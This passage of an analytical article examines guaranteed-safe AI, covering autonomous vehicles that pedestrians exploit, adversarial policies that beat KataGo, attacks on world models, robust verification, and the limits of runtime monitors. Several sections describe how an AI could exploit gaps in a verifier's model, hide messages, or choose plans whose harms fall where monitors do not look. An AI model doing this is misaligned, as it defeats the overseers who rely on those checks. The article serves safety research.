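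They programmed a real one-person vehicle to play this way and had 27 people cross its path 20 times each. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested situations, and the rise in their yielding as they approached fitted the model closely. But the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and a person on board could cut its power at any time. The best fit implied that pedestrians treated a conflict as no worse than a three-second delay. The operator made three emergency stops. Each time, the participant admitted to testing the operator on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive with no operator on board, so the safety precaution had changed the behaviour being studied.

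The remedy also conflicts with an absolute specification, because a vehicle validly certified never to touch anyone can't credibly threaten to. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close might be enough of a threat. A specification could permit that, but engineers would then have to certify that the near-misses are safe.

The cars' policies also change. A driver in Austin told InsideEVs, in *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, that she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. But Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the once deferential cars have become more assertive. People who learned to exploit the old policy may keep driving the same way after an update, in which case their behaviour matches neither r₀ nor a best response to the new policy.

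### Opponents who want the AI to fail

Some people set out to obstruct or damage automated vehicles. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) calls this "griefing," an online gaming term for harassing other players. In *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, Griffith describes how a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo in January 2026 and threatened to kill its three passengers. The car would not drive off while he stood close to it, and Waymo's support staff declined to move it. The attack lasted about six minutes.

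The car touched nobody, so a certificate that it never hits a person would have remained valid. The attacker didn't need an error in the world model, because he exploited behaviour that the specification requires. Protecting the passengers would take a specification that also covers harm to them while the car is stationary.

Board games allow a much stricter test of what a determined opponent can do. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The search applies the exact rules, so it always computes a move's effect on the board correctly.

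Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first opponent tricked KataGo into ending games too early and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another opponent. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough search to make it superhuman. The unpatched version still lost 72 per cent of games even when it examined ten million positions per move.

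These opponents make only legal moves, and they play Go so badly that amateurs beat them. They win by luring KataGo into letting them capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's model of the rules was perfect, but its network misjudged the positions these unfamiliar opponents created. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that KataGo hadn't explored such positions enough because it trained only by playing against itself.

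A verifier that used the exact rules of Go and checked every legal reply would detect the trap, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can do this. The result is therefore a reason for caution about verifiers that sample an opponent's replies or rely on a learned estimate of how dangerous a situation is, though not about a completed proof.

Tseng and colleagues then examined three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and they also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They trained new opponents against each:

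| Defence | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

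The defences did help. The opponent that beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent of games won only 4 per cent once that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one known attack took little computing. But an attacker who trains after the defender has finished can look for a new weakness, and training the opponent behind the 81 per cent figure took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

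Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against the AI than against perfect play. Finding an opponent that exploits the AI gives a lower bound on exploitability, but a certificate needs an upper bound, which a failed search for such an opponent doesn't provide. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument about testing in general, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

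### Outside attacks and the system's own optimizer

A Go opponent can influence KataGo only by placing stones, but attackers may also be able to corrupt a learned world model itself. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies openings for attack in a system's training data, sensor inputs, predictions and the memory it builds up in use. It uses "predictive safety illusion" to mean a false certificate that rests on a confident but wrong prediction. If developers use a corrupted model's imagined futures to train other systems, the damage can spread to those systems.

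How much a disturbance persists depends on the world model's design. In a small experiment, Parmar disturbed one observation and compared a model that carries memory forward with one that treats each observation separately. One step later, the error in the model with memory was 2.26 times as large as in the other. Further training on disturbed inputs cut the effect by 59.5 per cent. In a stand-in for another common design, which includes random variation, the ratio was 0.65, so memory doesn't always amplify an error.

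In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues observe that unsafe predictions can come from incomplete data as well as from deliberate manipulation, and that investigators have to separate the causes to know what went wrong. The system's own optimizer, which needs no attacker to find errors, differs from outsiders in what it controls and what it is after:

| Who searches | What they can change | What they are after |
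|---|---|---|
| Road users who adapt | Their own movements | Time or priority, normally without a collision |
| Hostile outsiders | Their own movements, and sometimes inputs, data or memory | A failure in reality |
| The system's optimizer | The policy or plan | A high score or a certificate in the model |

The optimizer chooses π to make a violation unlikely in the model, and a hostile outsider then chooses r to make it likely in reality. An ordinary optimizer isn't rewarded for real collisions, so it doesn't share the outsider's aim, but both benefit from situations that the model wrongly treats as safe. If the model leaves out a child between parked vans, the optimizer may choose a policy that speeds past the vans. Someone who wants to force an emergency stop then only has to notice where the vehicle drives fast. If the AI itself wanted a harmful plan approved, its aim would coincide with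 the outsider's, and it could propose a plan that relied on the outsider's help if the model left that help out.

A defence against either the optimizer or outside attackers may not stop the other. Securing the cameras and the training data does nothing to stop an optimizer, which needs only the model's evaluations of its proposals. Freezing the policy ends the optimizer's search but gives outside attackers a fixed target, as KataGo was. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to beat it, but a vehicle would then need recertification with every update.

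Most people on a street are much weaker opponents than the programs that beat KataGo. Those programs could practise against a copy of their target any number of times, and losing did them no harm. A pedestrian has only a few encounters to learn from and risks injury in each. She also can't cover five metres in a tenth of a second, so R is far smaller than everything one could write into a model. Cut-ins under 5 metres were rare, and some participants admitted relying on the safety operator, which both suggest that fear of injury restrains people. Waymo called the attack in San Francisco a "rare occurrence".

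Such restraints are weaker for someone who can interfere from a distance, or who has a copy of the driving software to practise on. A fleet also runs the same policy in every vehicle, so an attacker who finds a weakness once can use it many times. The strategy that beat KataGo even won some games against other Go programs without having been trained against them.

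## Can worst-case models and runtime monitoring restore the guarantee?

Engineers cannot foresee which drivers will exploit a fleet's caution or which attacker will find its weak point, but they would not have to if the model allowed for everything these people could do. A sound overapproximation does this because the outcomes it lists, M(s, a), include every real outcome, R(s, a), for every state s and action a.

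If a model lists every outcome that can really happen, a verifier can use it to prove that a plan causes no collision. Let S₀ be a set of starting states that includes the true one. Let S₁ contain every outcome the model lists for any state in S₀ and any action the plan might take there, and build S₂, S₃ and so on in the same way. Whenever the true state is in one of these sets, the next true state must be in the following set, because the model lists every real outcome. The true state therefore never leaves the sets, so if the verifier finds no collision in any of them, the plan causes none in reality.

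The proof does not depend on where the plan came from. An optimizer may have picked the fastest of a billion candidates, or an AI may have written the plan to cause harm, but neither can exploit an omission if the model has none. An uncertainty penalty, by contrast, protects people only where the model's estimated uncertainty matches its errors.

Soundness also removes several difficulties with recorded behaviour. A driver who learns to bully the vehicle, or someone who wants to force an emergency stop, is still choosing among movements that the model includes. Hidden cues between drivers don't matter either, because the verifier doesn't use the frequencies in the log.

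The proof depends on S₀ including the true starting state. A forward camera cannot see behind a parked van, so S₀ has to allow for a child behind every van. Soundness also doesn't protect against a harm that the specification leaves out, as in the attack on the Waymo in San Francisco.

### People as sets of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues model people with nondeterminism partly because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A set of possible behaviours, by contrast, can stay simple enough for people to inspect.

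The usual mathematics for this is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward r(s, a) for each state and action. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed a version for cases where the modeller knows only that the true probabilities lie in some set U(s, a). The value of a state is then

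V(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The policy picks the action a, and the calculation assumes the worst probabilities p that the set U(s, a) allows. As before, γ discounts later rewards. If U(s, a) includes every way of spreading probability over the listed outcomes, the minimum picks the worst outcome, which is pure nondeterminism. If U(s, a) has only one member, the equation is the ordinary one.

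To certify a fixed policy π, a verifier can calculate the worst chance of a collision within n steps:

Wₙ(s) = max over p in U(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) Wₙ₋₁(s′)

W is 1 in any state where a collision has happened, and W₀ is 0 in all others. Suppose that between 1 and 5 in every 1,000 pedestrians step out as the vehicle passes, and that it hits one in ten of those who do. The worst-case chance of a collision is then 0.0005 per pedestrian, or about 4.9 per cent over 100 pedestrians. If the specification allows 2 per cent, the verifier rejects the policy, even though the real figure could be as low as 1 per cent.

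The equations also let the worst case change from one step to the next, an assumption called rectangularity. Suppose a driver is either aggressive or timid. An aggressive driver causes a collision in 2 per cent of first encounters with the vehicle and never in the second, and a timid driver does the reverse. If the driver's type stays fixed, the true worst case over both encounters is 2 per cent. The robust calculation allows a driver who is aggressive first and timid afterwards, which gives almost 4 per cent. Rectangularity can therefore cause false alarms, but it also covers people who do change, and the calculation is generally much harder without it.

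These guarantees hold only if the true probabilities are in the set. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes safe policy improvement, one way to build such a set from data. This method keeps every world model that is plausible given the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. In the motorway example, 1,000 recorded merges would narrow the plausible yielding rates to about 85 to 89 per cent, which excludes the true rate of 55 per cent for a forced merge.

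### What the guarantee costs on a street

A vague model is easy to make sound, but it permits very little. For example, suppose pedestrians stand all along a street, 1 metre from the lane, and any of them may step out at 3 metres a second. A car brakes at 5 metres per second squared with no reaction delay. Under the specification, it must never touch anyone while moving.

A pedestrian who steps out reaches the lane after a third of a second. Since someone is always standing just ahead of the bumper, the car must be able to stop within that time. Braking from v metres a second takes v/5 seconds, so the car can travel at no more than about 1.7 metres a second, or 6 kilometres an hour, which is a brisk walking pace. At that speed, a kilometre takes ten minutes, compared with 72 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour.

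In general, with braking b, distance d, pedestrian speed u and reaction delay t, the limit is

v ≤ b (d/u − t)

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Highest speed the verifier can certify |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.7 m/s (6 km/h) |
| Pedestrians move at up to 1.5 m/s | 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) |
| Pedestrians move at up to 12 m/s | 0.4 m/s (1.5 km/h) |
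| The car takes 0.1 seconds to react | 1.2 m/s (4.2 km/h) |
| The car takes 0.35 seconds to react | None |
| The car brakes at 8 m/s² | 2.7 m/s (9.6 km/h) |
| Pedestrians stand 3 metres from the lane | 5 m/s (18 km/h) |

An engineer under pressure to make the car useful might assume that pedestrians move at most 1.5 metres a second, a normal walking pace. This doubles the car's permitted speed to 3.3 metres a second, but it leaves out a child who runs into the road at 3 metres a second. A planner rewarded for speed will drive at the new limit. When the child reaches the lane, the car is still moving at 1.7 metres a second and needs another 28 centimetres to stop. If she is closer than that, the car hits her, even though the safety proof is valid for the assumed pedestrian speed.

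That would be a slow collision. If the model left out people stepping into the road altogether, it would not stop the planner from choosing 50 kilometres an hour. From that speed, the car would have slowed only to 44 by the time the child reached the lane.

The original limit of 3 metres a second isn't sound either, because many adults can run faster. A top sprinter reaches about 12 metres a second, but can't reach that speed from a standing start one metre away. A better model would limit acceleration as well as speed, but engineers would then have to consider anyone already running when first seen.

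Engineers can let the vehicle drive faster by changing the street instead of the model. A railing would prevent most of the dangerous movements. The pavement could also be further away, though allowing 50 kilometres an hour would require a gap of 8.3 metres. Alternatively, engineers could relax the specification and accept a small probability of a collision, as human drivers implicitly do when they pass people at 30 kilometres an hour. The verifier would then need an upper limit on how often people step out. That limit is an empirical claim about how people react, and it can go out of date as they get used to the vehicle. It would also offer no protection from someone who steps out on purpose.

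### Can anyone build a useful sound model?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that guaranteed safe AI leaves the problem unsolved, because its advocates still have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He supports formal verification as one tool among several, but he would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

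His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should prove each sequence safe for humans before producing it. He says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that accurately predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. He contrasts this with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

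Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that soundness doesn't require this much precision. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. It would only have to model a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. Because the check is an overapproximation, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that even this check is too hard at present.

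Her example shows how a narrower question can make a sound model more realistic. But the model would still need a complete list of human surface proteins, and it could not miss a single dangerous pair. It also wouldn't show that a sequence is harmless, because DNA can code for a toxin that acts from outside the cell.

Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The hardest part to model was the bat's soft rubber, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, including all those against beginners. This is good evidence that a simplified model can be useful, but Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the robot's results aren't evidence that a useful model can be sound. A robot can win many matches even if its model is badly wrong about a few shots.

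A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The question matters because the approach is partly meant for AI systems that could manipulate the people they talk to. A model in which any message may lead its reader to do anything would be sound, but it would rule out sending any message.

Ammann's post offers a way to limit an AI's influence without modelling its readers. If the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline. Its choice then conveys at most one bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. This could work for a mathematical question with one answer. Medical advice and driving plans have many acceptable versions, and Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the AI has among them. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural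 language is too open-ended.

The two sides therefore agree more than their tone suggests. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. The complaint seems fair for social effects. Physics limits where a pedestrian can be one second from now, so a sound model of her movements is possible, if difficult, but no similar law limits how a market or an electorate might respond to a year of an AI system's actions.

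### Two general replies to the critics

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a system whose assumptions are implicit in its training data, because a regulator can, for example, look up the assumed pedestrian speed and object to it.

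Omissions are much harder to look up than stated assumptions. If a driving model leaves out a child behind some vans, it has no line stating that there are no children, so an auditor has to notice the gap. Strategies also differ in how hard they test their assumptions. If an AI searches through thousands of plans for one that passes, an omission that would seldom matter to an ordinary driver may determine which plan it finds. Critics need to examine the assumptions of their own preferred methods too, but that doesn't make a world model's assumptions likely to be true.

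The other reply is that dangerous AI requires a predictable world. In many loss-of-control scenarios, the AI carries out complicated plans very reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI can become this dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This argument has some force when a dangerous plan depends on a part of the world that engineers can model too, such as a computer network. But causing harm on purpose takes only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to consider every way a plan could go wrong. The programs that beat KataGo, for example, played Go badly but used one effective trick. An AI can also watch what happens and adjust, much as a commuter gets to work without predicting the traffic. Even if an untrusted AI contains an accurate model, it is of little use to a verifier if nobody can read or check it. An AI could also cause serious harm by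 accident, without any reliable plan.

### Monitors, short deployments and backup controllers

Because any model may omit something, proponents add a monitor and a backup controller after deployment. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if we really believed the guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition still holds.

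Ammann details one arrangement, called a black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller drives without anyone having to prove it safe. Before each action, the system checks whether a backup controller could still bring the vehicle to safety after that action. If not, the backup takes over while it still can. For a car, the backup might brake to a standstill, so the verifier has to look ahead only for as long as braking takes, not for the whole journey.

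Predicting less far ahead makes the calculation easier and gives the model's errors less time to build up. But the system still needs a model to predict whether the backup can succeed. On the street lined with pedestrians, braking works only if the car stops before anyone can reach the lane, so the safe speed is again at most 1.7 metres a second. If the engineers assume that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres a second, the system will wrongly treat 3.3 metres a second as slow enough to stop in time.

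The state that the backup treats as safe may also be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so the backup has to suit the situation. A stopped car can cause a crash on a motorway or leave its passengers within reach of an attacker.

As another precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers could approve an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each certificate then covers fewer steps and is more likely to hold. But ten consecutive 100-step certificates are no more likely to all hold than one 1,000-step certificate. Renewal lowers the risk only if the engineers learn something between periods and act on it.

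Monitors have similar limits. A monitor that has to see the model fail can be too late to prevent the first irreversible harm. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car driving at the wrongly certified speed of 3.3 metres a second. The monitor may detect within a tenth of a second that she is moving faster than the model allows, but by then the car is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm can't make it stop sooner. The alarm could still protect other children by slowing down the rest of the fleet.

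A wrong probability also takes time to detect. If the model predicts that 13 per cent of drivers will refuse to yield to a merge and the real figure is 45 per cent, a monitor could raise an alarm after four or more refusals in ten merges. This rule would catch the error 73 per cent of the time. If the model were right, it would give a false alarm 3 per cent of the time. But if the model predicts one collision in 10 million merges and the real rate is one in 100,000, the vehicle will make 100,000 merges on average before the first collision. Near misses might give an earlier warning if engineers know which ones tend to precede collisions.

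Some effects of a system's actions never reach the monitor. A vehicle with only a forward camera can't see the driver behind it swerve into a cyclist. An AI system that gives financial advice may not observe what its clients do with it, or how other investors respond. An AI could also avoid the alarm by choosing a plan whose harmful effects appear where nobody is measuring, or only after the monitoring ends.

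It is safer to raise the alarm before the system enters a situation its model covers poorly. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a quicker route it has seldom used. Its model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. He proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data. He presents this as a research agenda, without experiments showing how well a system can detect which situations its model covers poorly. The method could plausibly detect that a robot has seldom used a route, but it would be less likely to detect that people on a familiar route have changed their habits.

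### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, a British research agency, had planned to test the approach on physical systems. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials.

The first change came in November 2025, when Dalrymple told ARIA why he had stopped selecting a team to develop the programme's own machine learning. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

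The programme, which Ammann now directs in Dalrymple's place, then dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical projects, in which software would have controlled physical processes. These were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

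With international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, Ammann has also turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that rest on clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. A separate team then tries to break each system.

These reasons don't include a finding that people are impossible to model, so the change doesn't settle the dispute with the critics, but it postpones the test that would help settle it. Physical systems remain a later goal, and the programme's list of possible applications includes robots in human environments. For complex subjects such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann expects that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker goal, because a consistent model can still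 leave out how people will react.

### Software as an easier case

Software suits worst-case verification far better than a street does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small programs that developers normally use to test the libraries with random data. The proofs establish that these programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

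Here the chip's designers have already written most of the world model. A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does to the memory and registers, and manufacturers build chips to follow that definition. Nobody has to infer the rules from recordings, and the processor follows the same rules when it runs a new program.

The inputs come from outside the program, possibly from an attacker, so the proofs treat them as nondeterministic. This causes far fewer problems for a program than for a car on the street. An attacker can send any sequence of bytes, but each byte has only 256 possible values, and the model can include them all. A program can also reject a malformed file and carry on, whereas a car has to stop for a pedestrian who behaves unexpectedly.

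Checking every input can reveal faults that random tests miss for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired some of the faults it found and then proved the corrected versions safe.

The model can still leave things out. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, but most servers use other processors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In one such attack, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that it changes data stored nearby, an effect that the definition of the instruction set doesn't cover.

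A program that never crashes may still not do what its users need. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Even the easy case, verifying a program, becomes harder when the specification depends on people.

Verified software can also make physical systems safer. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. But the proofs covered the helicopter's software, not its flight. Dickson draws the same distinction for the Perseverance Mars mission, whose engineers verified the landing software but could not prove the craft would land safely. For the vehicle on the street, a similar proof could show that the software always sends the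 braking command within a tenth of a second of detecting a person in the road. To know whether that is soon enough, the engineers would still need a limit on how fast people can move.
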